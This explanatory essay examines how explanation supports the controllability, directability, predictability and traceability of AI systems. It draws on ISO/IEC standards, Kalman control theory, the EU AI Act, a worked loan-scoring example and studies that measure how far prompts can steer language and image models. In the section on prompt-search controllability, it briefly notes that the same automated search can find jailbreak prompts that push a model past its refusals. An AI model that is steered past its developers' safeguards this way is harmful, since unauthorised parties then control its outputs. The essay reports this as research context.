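# Controllability, Predictability and Traceability of AI Systems, and What Explanation Contributes to Each

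## Transparency, explanation and the properties they are meant to support

A system is explainable if someone can express its important factors in a way people understand. In the 1970s, artificial intelligence researchers were already looking for ways to make "expert systems", programs built from hand-written rules, explain their advice, because the rules had become too complex for users to follow. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, date the revival of the subject to 2016 and give three causes: developers needed tools to explain the results of multi-layer neural networks, the European Union had just adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, and industrial firms wanted to put AI into safety-critical systems.

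Neural networks made the problem harder because nobody writes their rules. Training sets a network's parameters from data, and the resulting model can involve millions of interdependent features. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that people can fully grasp such a model's decision criteria, but notes that transparency remains one of the principles AI ethics frameworks cite most often.

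People who ask for transparency usually want it so that they can stop a system (controllability), steer it (directability), foresee its mistakes (predictability), find out afterwards what happened (traceability), check what its makers claim (verifiability) and get a wrong decision changed (contestability). People often assume that an explainable system will have all six properties. Testing that assumption requires some care about what counts as an explanation, which researchers disagree about.

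### Four terms with unsettled meanings

Transparency is the degree to which appropriate information about a system reaches the people who need it. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model turns inputs into outputs, or what its internal parts compute. An explanation is an account, given to someone on a particular occasion, of why a system produced an output or how it works. Explainability is a property of the system itself, so a bank can have a fully explainable system without giving anyone an explanation.

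Many authors define these terms differently. Mittelstadt, who says that no broadly agreed definitions exist, sorts the terms by the question each one answers. Interpretability concerns how a model functions or how it arrived at an output, and transparency concerns how people designed, tested and govern the system. On his usage, a company could therefore be transparent about its testing of a model that nobody can interpret. Beaudouin and colleagues, citing the dictionary, treat explainability and interpretability as synonyms. They count disclosure as transparency even when the reader cannot understand what the company has disclosed. They also treat explainability as part of transparency, while other authors treat transparency as part of explainability, and official frameworks group the terms in their own ways.

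Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021), in *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, collected published definitions and found that researchers had at some point defined each key term as how understandable the system is to humans. They propose calling a system transparent when it discloses information and explainable when it clarifies that information. A rescue robot that proposes to search the kitchen discloses its plan, and it clarifies the plan if it adds that its sensors show two trapped people there. In their framework, interpretability describes what the human teammate knows, while explainability describes something the system does. They note that Rosenfeld and Richardson use these two words almost exactly the other way round.

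Beaudouin and colleagues think such differences in definition matter only as evidence that there is no consensus. That seems right for most purposes, but some definitions assume the answer to a question that should be investigated. For example, Mittelstadt reports a definition on which a model is interpretable if a well-informed person could consistently predict its outputs. Adopting this definition makes interpretability sufficient for predictability without any experimental evidence.

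A similar difficulty affects the most exact definition of an explanation in this literature, which comes from *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019). A representation E of some information is an explanation of a matter X for a target group G if and only if processing E makes any representative member of G understand X. A system is explainable, with respect to X and G, if some means can produce such an E, whether that is the system itself, another program, or an engineer who writes a manual.

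Defining an explanation as an account that makes its audience understand is useful because anyone who calls a system "explainable" must then say what it explains and to whom. But it also makes success part of the definition. A refusal letter that baffled its reader would not count as an explanation, and explanations would improve understanding by definition. The looser sense of explanation, an account given to someone, allows for explanations that fail.

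### The loan example: global and local explanations

Take a bank that scores loan applicants by a fixed formula and approves anyone who reaches 60:

Score = 40 + 0.5 × income in thousands − 8 × missed payments

One applicant has an income of 48 thousand, and her file records one missed payment that was actually someone else's. Her score is 40 + 24 − 8 = 56, and the bank refuses the loan. She would have been approved with an income of 56 thousand, which would have raised her score to exactly 60, or without the missed payment, which would have raised it to 64.

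A global explanation covers how a model works as a whole. In the loan example, it consists of the formula and the threshold, which let anyone compute the bank's answer for every possible applicant. A local explanation covers one output or a small group of outputs. In this example, it is the sum that ends in 56. Mittelstadt reserves the strongest kind of global interpretability, which he calls holistic, for models that a single person can fully comprehend, and he thinks it practical only for relatively simple models. The loan formula easily qualifies because it has only two inputs. This makes it a favourable case for explanation, since opacity cannot be the cause of anything that still goes wrong.

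A local explanation need not be complete. According to Mittelstadt, it can be enough to name one critically influential feature. The bank could therefore accurately write "your income was too low", since another 8 thousand would have put the applicant over the approval threshold. It could also accurately write "your file shows a missed payment". She has reason to dispute that entry, but she would learn of it only from the second letter. After reading the first, she might reasonably try to earn more instead.

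When a model is too large to read, developers often build an approximation model, a simpler model that imitates the original closely enough for people to study it instead. Some approximations imitate the whole model, while others imitate it only around a particular case. Mittelstadt describes a resulting trade-off between how much insight the approximation gives, how simple it is and how wide a range of cases it covers. In the loan formula, an extra thousand of income adds half a point for everybody, but in a model with curves and thresholds, that might be true for applicants who earn about 48 thousand and false for those who earn 90 thousand. Researchers often call the approximation itself an "explanation". Mittelstadt finds this confusing and would rather treat it as a tool for deriving statements about the original.

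### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right to the person who receives it. An explanation can be both, but it is not guaranteed to be.

Bohlender and Köhl distinguish faithful explanations from "made up stories" by whether the explanation carries information about the thing it explains. In their example, a car navigation system puzzles the driver by routing the car off the freeway and back on at the next opportunity. It does this because it received a radio message about an accident on the section it avoids. The system's message log contains that reason in a form an engineer could use but an average driver could not. An accident symbol on the map gives the driver the same information at a glance. Both explanations are faithful because neither the log entry nor the symbol would have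 appeared without the message.

The same test applies to the bank's letters. Suppose the bank told the applicant that she had not been in her present job long enough. She might well believe it, since lenders do consider job tenure, but the formula has no term for employment, and the explanation would have been the same whatever her score. A stock phrase such as "insufficient credit quality" is little better if every refused applicant receives it, because she cannot learn from it which of the two inputs led to her refusal. Mittelstadt lists the exploitation of trust through deceptive or false explanations among the alleged risks of opening systems to scrutiny.

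The recipient's satisfaction does not show whether an explanation has succeeded either. Bohlender and Köhl distinguish understanding something from merely feeling that one has understood it, and suggest measuring what people can do after an explanation, for example whether an engineer can now find and repair a fault. They caution, however, that an engineer who receives the finished repair can also fix the fault without having understood anything.

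An explanation can describe a system's calculation faithfully and still cite something that never happened. In the loan case, "The system subtracted 8 points for a missed payment" is a faithful explanation of the score, but the applicant's file is wrong and they never missed that payment. Bohlender and Köhl's practice of asking exactly what is being explained helps here, because "why did the system give 56?" and "did this person miss a payment?" are different questions, and a correct answer to the first is no evidence about the second. A letter that reads "you missed a payment" presents an explanation of the score as a fact about the applicant.

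Other kinds of explanation might have served her better. Mittelstadt cites a classification by the UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute that distinguishes explanations of a decision's rationale from explanations of the data behind it, and also lists explanations of responsibility, fairness, safety and performance, and social impact. An explanation of the data could have identified the source of the missed payment entry, provided the bank knew it.

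### Six properties and the questions they answer

The six properties differ in what people ask and in when they ask it.

| Property | Question | When people ask it | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability | Can someone outside the system intervene in its functioning? | During operation | Can a bank officer halt the scoring or block a refusal? |
| Directability | Can someone redirect the system while it works, without stopping it? | During operation | Can the officer have scores just below 60 sent to a person while scoring continues? |
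| Predictability | Can people anticipate its outputs, or whether they will be successful and safe? | Before operation, or before each output | Could anyone have foreseen this refusal? |
| Traceability | Can someone reconstruct from records how an output came about? | After the output | Where did the missed payment come from, and which version of the formula did the bank use? |
| Verifiability | Can someone check whether a stated claim is true? | Before, during or after, depending on the claim | Did this applicant miss a payment? |
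| Contestability | Can affected people challenge a decision and have it reviewed and, where wrong, changed? | After the decision | Can she have the entry removed and the refusal reversed? |

The timing refers to when someone asks the question, but the preparation often has to come earlier. If the bank kept no records of a decision, nobody can reconstruct it afterwards.

### Sufficient, necessary, helpful or irrelevant

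An explanation can contribute to a property in different degrees. It is sufficient if the property holds whenever people have the explanation. Saying that explanation *secures* a property means that it is sufficient. An explanation is necessary if the property cannot hold without it. It is helpful if it is neither sufficient nor necessary but makes the property easier to achieve or increases how much of it is achieved. Otherwise it is irrelevant.

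If explanation is sufficient for a property, it doesn't follow that it is necessary, or vice versa. A system that people can explain but that lacks the property is a counterexample to sufficiency, and a system that nobody can explain but that has the property is a counterexample to necessity. Whether explanation helps is harder to settle by argument and generally requires comparing people who received an explanation with people who did not. How much an explanation contributes can also depend on its type. For one purpose, a global account may be very useful and a local account useless, while for another purpose the reverse may be true.

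Claims about explainability blur these grades, partly because of their wording. Beaudouin and colleagues write that the ability to explain an algorithm's inner workings is "critical to achieve trust and accountability". Strictly read, this means that explanation is necessary, but readers can easily take it to mean that an explained system is therefore accountable. Later in the same paper, they more precisely call explainability an input to accountability, alongside traceability and auditability, which implies that explainability alone is not enough.

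Explanation can also seem sufficient by itself because the other inputs are often already in place. Suppose a bank has an appeals desk, staff with the authority to reopen files, and a routine for correcting credit records. If it starts to explain its refusals, applicants will start to win appeals, and the explanations will seem to be the whole cause. A bank with none of these arrangements could send identical letters without changing any outcomes. The explanations worked at the first bank because everything else an appeal needed was already there.

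Mittelstadt treats traceability as a requirement for explaining a model's behaviour after the event, because nobody can compute the explanation without the right data. This reverses the natural assumption that explaining a decision makes it traceable. Explanation is also not always necessary on his account, since knowing how a model reached its answer may be irrelevant to the problem when errors have little or no impact, or when predictive performance is the only concern.

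### The EU AI Act and its timetable

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies to companies that provide AI systems, organisations that deploy them, and importers and distributors, with duties that depend on the level of risk. Apart from bans, its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses; the law firm COBALT gives recruitment, education, law enforcement and creditworthiness assessment as examples. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts.

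The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved both dates. The Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 did not change.

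| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Chapters I and II: definitions, AI literacy and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose AI models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | All provisions without a date of their own |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions in Article 5 on AI-generated intimate and child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content under Article 50(2) for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
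| 2 December 2027 | Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3 (except Article 6(5)), for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | The same sections for Annex I products |

Older systems receive gentler treatment. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market or in service before its date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A bank that uses AI to assess creditworthiness would therefore face the high-risk duties from 2 December 2027, and might escape them for longer with an older system that it left alone. (Whether a formula as simple as the one in the loan example would count as an AI system at all is another matter.)

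It is less clear when Article 86, the Act's right to an explanation, takes effect. The article entitles a person significantly and adversely affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, as reproduced on activeMind.legal's *Article 86* page. The postponement did not affect Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so on its face the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and Article 6, which classifies those systems as high-risk, does not apply to them until 2 December 2027. It is an open question whether a refused applicant could rely on Article 86 before then.

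## Controllability: intervening in a system's operation

The refused loan applicant would receive an explanation under Article 86 after the bank had made its decision. Controllability concerns an earlier moment, when a bank officer might still have stopped the scoring or withheld the refusal.

The definition of controllability as openness to outside intervention comes from the joint standards of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022) defines the basic vocabulary, with separate headings for controllability, explainability, predictability and transparency under trustworthiness. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) adopts the definition and sets out what a system needs to meet it.

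An automated system can still be controllable. ISO/IEC 22989 defines an automated system as one that works without human intervention under specified conditions, and an autonomous system as one that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight. The bank's scoring formula is automated but not autonomous, and an officer could still have the power to overrule it.

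### The two conditions in TS 8200

According to ISO/IEC TS 8200, a system is controllable if it meets two conditions:

- It can represent its states to a controller well enough for the controller to control it.
- It can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and these change its state.

A state is a stage of operation, such as "scoring", "halted" or "waiting for an officer". The controller must be authorised and external to the AI system, but need not be human. It could be a separate program that halts the scoring whenever refusals double overnight.

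A bank could meet one condition without the other. An officer who had a halt button but could not see the scoring would not know when to press it. If the button were disconnected, the officer could not stop the refusals, even with a detailed live display.

TS 8200 separates safe states from correct operation, so a system can be unsafe while working as specified, or safe while failing to do so. Its example of the second is close to the loan case. A system blocks a loan because it has wrongly predicted a credit risk, and ISO/IEC comments that this failure does not mean the system has entered an unsafe state. The example fits awkwardly with the specification's definition of a safe state as one without unwanted consequences, since the applicant did not want to be refused. A controller who intervened only in states that the bank had labelled unsafe might therefore let every wrongful refusal through.

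ISO/IEC asks designers to identify a system's states and check that the list is complete, but concedes that they cannot fully do this for deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. Nobody can determine all of a deep learning model's possible outputs in advance, so unidentified states "can always exist". Designers cannot test a way out of a state they do not know about, so they have reason to include at least one control that works whatever the model is doing, such as a switch that disconnects it from the system that sends out the letters.

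### Control points, handovers and loss of control

TS 8200 calls any part of a system's interface where someone can apply a control a *control point*. A *span of control* is the subset of control points that serve a particular purpose. Suppose the bank's system has a switch that halts all scoring, a button that holds a single refusal, and a setting for the approval threshold. The switch and the button belong to the span of control for stopping wrongful refusals. Lowering the threshold from 60 to 56 would get this applicant her loan, but it would also approve everyone else who scored between 56 and 60. ISO/IEC considers control effective only if the controller uses the correct span, the control works as intended, and its side effects are acceptable.

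In a *transfer of control*, one controller releases a set of control points (disengagement) and another takes them over (engagement), possibly with a confirmation. If the day officer logs out at 6:00 and the night officer logs in at 6:10, the system sends out refusals for ten minutes while nobody can hold them. Under TS 8200, designers should plan for uncertainty on both sides of a transfer, since the incoming officer may not know what the system is doing and the system may be halfway through changing state.

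The *cost of control* includes the time, energy and other resources an intervention uses, and its effects on the outside world. For example, halting the scoring to protect one applicant delays everyone else in the queue. Some effects are irreversible. ISO/IEC considers this a particular concern in manufacturing and material processing, where stopping a machine does not undo the cuts it has already made.

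An *out of control state* is an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions. TS 8200 lists communication failures, defects, resource shortages and security problems as causes. A system in this state may otherwise work normally. For example, if the network that carries the bank's halt command goes down, the scoring may continue as usual, and the officers may discover the loss of control only when they next try to intervene.

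ISO/IEC calls controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Oversight also requires an available person with enough time and authority to use the controls.

### The older sense from control theory

Control engineers have a stricter and more exact definition, which goes back to Rudolf Kalman's work around 1960. It applies to systems of the form

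x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

Here x(t) is a list of n numbers that describes the state at time t, and u(t) is the controller's input. The matrix A determines how the state changes on its own, and B determines which parts of the state the input affects. The system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other. This is true exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, A^(n−1)B] has rank n, which means its columns point in n independent directions.

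The columns list the directions in which the controller can push the state. An input immediately changes the state by a multiple of B. A turns that change into a multiple of AB one step later, a multiple of A²B the step after that, and so on. If n of these directions are independent, the controller can combine inputs to reach any state. Checking n columns is enough because later ones never add a new direction.

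Take a cart on a track, whose state consists of its position and its speed. At each step the cart's speed adds to its position, and the speed stays the same unless someone changes it:

A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

Suppose the cart has an accelerator that changes its speed, so that B = (0, 1). Then AB = (1, 1). The columns (0, 1) and (1, 1) are independent, so the rank is 2 and the cart is controllable. To take it from rest at position 0 to position 5 at speed 2, the controller enters 5 and then −3. The first input gives the cart a speed of 5. During the next step it moves 5 places while the second input reduces its speed to 2.

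If the accelerator is replaced with a device that shifts the cart along the track without affecting its speed, B becomes (1, 0). AB is then also (1, 0), so the two columns are identical and the rank is 1. The controller can put the cart at any position, but a cart that starts at rest stays at speed 0. Knowing both matrices, the cart's exact state and the effect of every input would not enable the controller to bring that cart to speed 2.

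Observability is the matching property for measurement. A system is observable if someone can work out its state from its outputs over a finite period. If the sensors report y(t) = Cx(t), the system is observable when the matrix formed by stacking C, CA, …, CA^(n−1) has rank n. *When do World Models Successfully Learn Dynamical Systems?* (2025) credits this matrix to Kalman, and *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) sets out both rank tests side by side. On the cart, a position sensor has C = (1, 0) and CA = (1, 1), which gives rank 2, because the controller can work out the speed from two successive positions after allowing for any known input. A speedometer has C = (0, 1) and CA = (0, 1), which gives rank 1, so its readings never reveal the cart's position.

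| Controller can change | Sensor measures | Controllable? | Observable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Position | Yes | Yes |
| Speed | Speed | Yes | No |
| Position | Position | No | Yes |
| Position | Speed | No | No |

All four combinations are possible, so neither property implies the other.

Observability is close to the TS 8200 condition that a system represent its states to a controller. Kalman's controllability, however, is much stricter than the TS 8200 condition on instructions. It requires that every state be reachable, while ISO/IEC requires only that the system can reach target states that its stakeholders find acceptable. A loan system whose only control was a reliable stop switch could satisfy TS 8200 and still fall far short of Kalman's controllability. For most safety purposes, the weaker requirement seems better. Nobody needs to be able to make a loan system approve every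 applicant, and the bank would probably want that to be impossible.

### Attempts to measure the controllability of generative models

Kalman's rank test assumes that A and B describe the system exactly, which they do not for most neural networks. *Control-Theoretic View of Neural ODEs* (2026) applies a version of the test to networks that behave like continuously changing physical systems. It approximates the network as a linear system around one chosen trajectory, so passing the test indicates only what inputs can achieve near that trajectory.

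Other researchers have adapted or simplified the networks. Mamba is a family of language models built from layers that resemble the equation above. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, describes variants of Mamba whose matrices have a special form that guarantees their hidden states are controllable and observable, with reported gains in accuracy and training efficiency. *Reachability and asymptotics of Gaussian Transformer dynamics* (2026) studies an idealised version of the Transformer, the design behind most large language models. It proves that if the inputs form a bell-shaped cloud of points, a suitable choice of parameters can turn it exactly into any other bell-shaped cloud that spreads across the same number of dimensions, but no choice can change that number.

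These results concern hidden states and layer parameters, and a bank officer typing instructions to a chatbot has access to neither. For users, it matters which outputs they can get by writing prompts. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) calls a language model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input leads to it almost surely within a limited number of steps. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava, Looi and colleagues think the definition should also cover meaningless text, since real systems have to deal with it. Under their strict definition, a model is controllable if, for every starting text and every possible sequence of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), some prompt produces that sequence. Nobody could check this, so they also propose a measurable substitute. They call a model k-ε controllable on a dataset if, in at least a fraction 1 − ε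 of cases, some prompt of at most k tokens produces the desired output.

Bhargava and colleagues tested then-current Falcon and Llama models on passages from Wikipedia. They used an automated search to look for a short prompt that, placed before a passage, would make a chosen token the model's most likely continuation. Prompts of up to 10 tokens worked in over 97% of cases when the chosen token was the one that actually came next in the passage, and in at least 85% when it was any of the 75 tokens the model had originally rated most likely. Sometimes a prompt of 4 tokens or fewer made one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

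This is a high degree of controllability, but it is control over one token at a time, using prompts that a person would be unlikely to think of. It is also not obviously desirable, because other researchers have used the same kind of search to write "jailbreak" prompts, which make a model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. If a few well-chosen tokens can steer a model almost anywhere, anyone who finds them can steer it, whereas ISO/IEC defines the controller as someone authorised.

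*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) measures whole outputs instead. It treats a conversation as a control system in which the inputs are the user's messages and the output is a score of the model's reply, such as its length or formality. The *reachable set* contains the scores that users can obtain from one particular opening. The *controllable set* contains the scores they can obtain from all openings or, in the version used for the experiments, from at least 90% of them. The paper also measures calibration, which is how closely the score matches what the user asked for, because a model that can write at every level of formality may still give the wrong level in response to each request.

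Their method estimates these sets by sampling. Suppose there are N possible categories of output. If a tester draws at least

m = max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1−p))

samples, then with probability at least 1−δ they will include every category that comes up with probability p or more. To detect whether a model can give both safe and unsafe answers (N = 2) with 95% confidence and p = 1%, 368 samples are enough. The formula needs no knowledge of how the model works. However, the result depends on the prompts sampled. A type of answer that appears once in 10,000 samples counts as negligible in this test, although somebody who searched for it deliberately, as Bhargava and colleagues did, might produce it every time. Including answers that rare would take about 37,000 samples.

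In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for a story with a specified formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, they told the model its story's score and whether the story was too formal or too informal. With instructions alone, none of the models became fully controllable within five turns. With five examples at the start, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The feedback often made the models overshoot, so a story that was too formal was followed by one that was too informal.

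Larger Qwen models did better, but even the 14-billion-parameter version, when given no examples, missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for choosing levels at random. The same models could do very well on other tasks. Gemma3-4B, for example, was almost perfectly calibrated when asked for an odd or even number or a text of a given length. The best image model missed the requested number of objects by a median of 3.5 when asked for between 0 and 20, and controlling where an object appeared was even harder.

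These language models are all far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, which may well handle formality easily. Cheng and colleagues stress that their guarantees hold only for the prompts, openings and scoring method of each experiment. The finding that will probably last is that controllability varies so much between tasks that success on one is poor evidence about another.

Even when an output is reachable, people may be unable to find the prompt that leads to it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate what a model can produce from how well users can steer it there. They divide a user's disappointment into two gaps:

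(best imaginable result − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − what the user gets)

To isolate failures of steering, researchers had ten image models generate 554 pictures. They showed each picture to a participant, who had five attempts to make the same model reproduce it. Since the model had already produced the picture, no failure could be due to a lack of ability. Other people rated 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory, and the fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Rewriting the first prompt without seeing the target was enough to achieve more than half of this improvement.

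Poorly written prompts do not seem to explain these failures. In 54% of cases, judges thought a participant's first prompt described the target better than it described the picture the model made from it. Vafa and colleagues got more than twice the improvement when users picked from suggested variations of the image instead of rewriting text. They add that steerability alone is easy to achieve, because a model that can make only one picture is perfectly steerable.

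### Users, operators and drivers

The results on steering show why it matters who is controlling the system. *Quality model for AI systems* (ISO/IEC 25059, 2023) defines *user controllability* as how well a user can intervene, appropriately and in time, to affect what an AI system does. It classes this as part of usability, so a confusing menu can reduce it. According to ISO/IEC TS 8200, the two standards differ in emphasis, with 25059 concentrating on the interface and TS 8200 on the functions behind it. A halt function that takes four screens to reach might satisfy TS 8200 but give poor user controllability.

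ISO/IEC 25059 has a separate term, *intervenability*, for how well an operator can step in to prevent harm. This depends on whether the operator can see the system's state and move it from an unsafe state to a safe one. An applicant who can correct her income on the bank's form before submitting it has some user controllability, but only the bank's staff have intervenability. The definitions of user controllability and intervenability both require timely intervention. TS 8200's basic definition of controllability does not, though the standard counts time among the costs of control.

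ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines controllability differently again, as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the driver" (quoted in Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026, *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*). Engineers rate each hazard's severity, exposure and controllability, and the three ratings determine how strict the safety requirements are. Controllability ratings run from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Controllability here means control of the dangerous situation, not necessarily of the faulty component. If a lane-keeping system stops responding to commands but the driver can easily overpower it at the wheel, the system is in an out of control state by ISO/IEC's definition, yet the hazard may still be controllable under ISO 26262.

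A driverless car has no driver whose reactions engineers could rate. Shinde and colleagues propose to replace the driver's part with two measures. *Transferability* is the car's ability to switch from its main driving system to a fallback that brings it to a safe condition in time. *Predictability* is how well pedestrians and other road users can anticipate what the car will do before they have to act themselves. Each has four classes, from 0 (best) to 3 (worst), and the proposal combines them as

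C = min(3, T + penalty)

where the penalty is 0 for predictability classes P0 and P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. A car with a reliable fallback (T1) whose movements confuse cyclists at some junctions (P2) would therefore rate as C2.

The proposal also compares the fallback that engineers designed with the one that test results support. A car may be designed to pull onto the hard shoulder when its main system fails, which could give it a T1 rating. Where the shoulder is blocked, it may only be able to stop in its lane, which is closer to T2. Shinde and colleagues want engineers to report this gap separately for each set of driving conditions rather than as an average.

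The proposal has no official standing, and its formula is meant as an illustration that still needs calibration against real hazards. The proposal also changes what controllability implies. ISO/IEC's controller can be a machine, so a fallback system that is separate enough from the main one might count as a controller under TS 8200 as well. But a driverless car could then get the best rating, C0, even if nobody inside or outside can stop it. People who ask for controllable AI generally want some person to be able to intervene, and this rating would not show whether anyone can.

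### What explanation adds to control

Explanation is not sufficient for controllability. The cart without an accelerator is a counterexample under Kalman's definition, because two small matrices explain it completely but nobody can control its speed. The loan system is a counterexample under ISO/IEC's definition if its software has no halt switch and sends letters automatically, because no officer can then stop a refusal, even though everybody at the bank can read the formula.

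Explanation is not necessary for the basic ability to intervene. An officer can disconnect a neural network that nobody understands. ISO/IEC TS 8200 recommends controllability partly to compensate for missing explanations, noting that it can be important where a system's techniques "cannot provide full explainability or verifiable behaviours". That advice makes sense only if people can control systems they cannot fully explain. Cheng and colleagues measured controllability while treating every model as a black box.

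Controllability in ISO/IEC's sense requires a limited kind of transparency, because one of TS 8200's two conditions is that the controller has information about the system's state. But a report of that state need not be an explanation. The message "Application 412: about to refuse" is enough for an officer to hold the letter, even though it gives no reason for the refusal.

Explanations help the controller decide whether to intervene and how. An officer who sees only that an applicant scored 56 has little reason to hold her refusal rather than another. The sum 40 + 24 − 8 shows that a single missed payment made the difference, so the officer may decide to check that entry before the letter goes out. The benefit depends on the explanation being faithful. If the display wrongly attributed the refusal to the applicant's time in her job, the officer might hold the letter but check the wrong entry.

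Explanation can also show why control fails. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their black-box method can identify outputs that users cannot reach but cannot trace the cause inside the model. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) uses control theory to estimate how easily the input can influence each hidden neuron and how strongly that neuron affects the output. It is disputed whether such knowledge gives people better control of large models. The cart's problem is simple to diagnose because the entry for speed in B is zero. An engineer who reads that entry knows that the cart needs an accelerator, but must still fit one before anyone can change its speed.

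## Directability and meaningful human control

A stop switch may make the bank's loan system controllable, but the officer can't use it to hold one application without halting all the others. Directability, the capacity to redirect a system while it works, would let the officer send borderline cases to a colleague instead.

### Observability, predictability and directability

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, paired directability with observability. They argued that users should be able to see what an automated system is doing and what it will do next, and to redirect it fluently when they see a need to intervene. They think many systems that combine people and machines work at all only because the people are resourceful enough to compensate for machines that show them little and are hard to redirect. For this reason, they think the usual assumption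 that "human error" explains poor joint performance is backwards.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, made foresight a requirement of its own. Coactive design is a method for building robots that work as people's teammates, rather than as remote-controlled tools or independent machines. It has three requirements:

- **Observability:** each party makes the relevant parts of its status, and of what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings, visible to the others.
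- **Predictability:** each party acts predictably enough for the others to rely on its actions when they plan their own.
- **Directability:** each party can direct the others' behaviour and take direction from them.

How much of each property a team needs depends on how its members rely on one another. A dependency is *hard* if one party cannot do the task without help, and *soft* if help only makes the work more reliable or efficient. Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide just enough of the three properties to support the relationships they have chosen, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

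### Interdependence analysis

To find out what an interface needs, designers using this method break the task into subtasks and list the knowledge, skills and abilities each one requires. For every way of dividing the work, they rate how well the performer could manage alone and how much each teammate could help. The ratings use four colours, which have different meanings for performers and teammates.

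| Colour | Performer | Supporting team member |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do only part of it | Must help |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

One of the paper's examples is a robot that Terrence Fong described in 2001. It can steer around obstacles, but it sometimes misjudges whether it could drive through one (yellow). A remote operator can judge this better (also yellow), so the designer decides to support that help. To do so, the operator must be able to see the obstacle (observability), the operator's judgement must change what the robot does (directability), and the robot must reliably ask before it proceeds (predictability). Fong met all three requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question.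 If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself.

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a simulated disaster-response contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In one task, a humanoid robot had to pick up a hose. The team recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay it, but the robot could not check its grip and the script gave the operator no chance to do so. After many failures, the team made the script run one step at a time, with a preview of each action. This made the robot's behavior observable and predictable, but an operator who saw a mistake coming could only abort and write a new script. The team therefore let the operator change, repeat or skip any step.

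Over five runs of the hose task, the team used 50 scripts, half of which needed no intervention. The operator paused scripts about nine times per run and corrected them about seven times. Eight scripts still failed, and the team recovered from all eight. Rarely used controls also mattered. The operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen, but the team would have failed three of the five runs without the option of setting each joint separately.

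The team won the contest with 52 of 60 points, and the runners-up scored 39. This is encouraging but not a controlled test of coactive design, because the teams also differed in their software and operators, and the account comes from the winners. The history of the script is better evidence for the narrower point that being able to foresee a mistake did not help much until the operator could do something about it.

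### How directability differs from controllability

Directability is usually partial. The contest delayed all communication by at least half a second, so an operator could decide where the robot's hand should go but could do little to control its footsteps or balance.

Directability also applies during the task. If the bank lowers its approval threshold overnight, the next day's applicants face a different system, but nobody redirected the scoring while it was under way.

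Finally, directability can run in both directions. ISO/IEC's definition distinguishes a controller from the system being controlled. Johnson and colleagues also count the machine's influence on the person, and they include suggestions and warnings as well as commands. Their virtual arm turned red when the real arm could not reach a position, which steered the operator towards a different one. Under this broader definition, a system directs an officer when its explanation changes her mind about a refusal. This is welcome if the explanation is faithful, but a merely plausible one may lead her to miss an error that she would otherwise have caught.

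A system can also be directable without offering much control. For example, an officer might be able to divert borderline cases but not halt the scoring, even if a faulty data feed corrupts every file at once.

### Intervention without constant monitoring

An operator with one robot can manage seven corrections in a run of at most half an hour, but nobody could give that much attention to every process in an automated warehouse. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, therefore looks for a way to intervene occasionally without watching all the time. ISO/IEC also uses the term "intervenability", but Herrmann requires the intervention to be temporary, so that the system resumes normal operation after a set time, a certain event or a single case.

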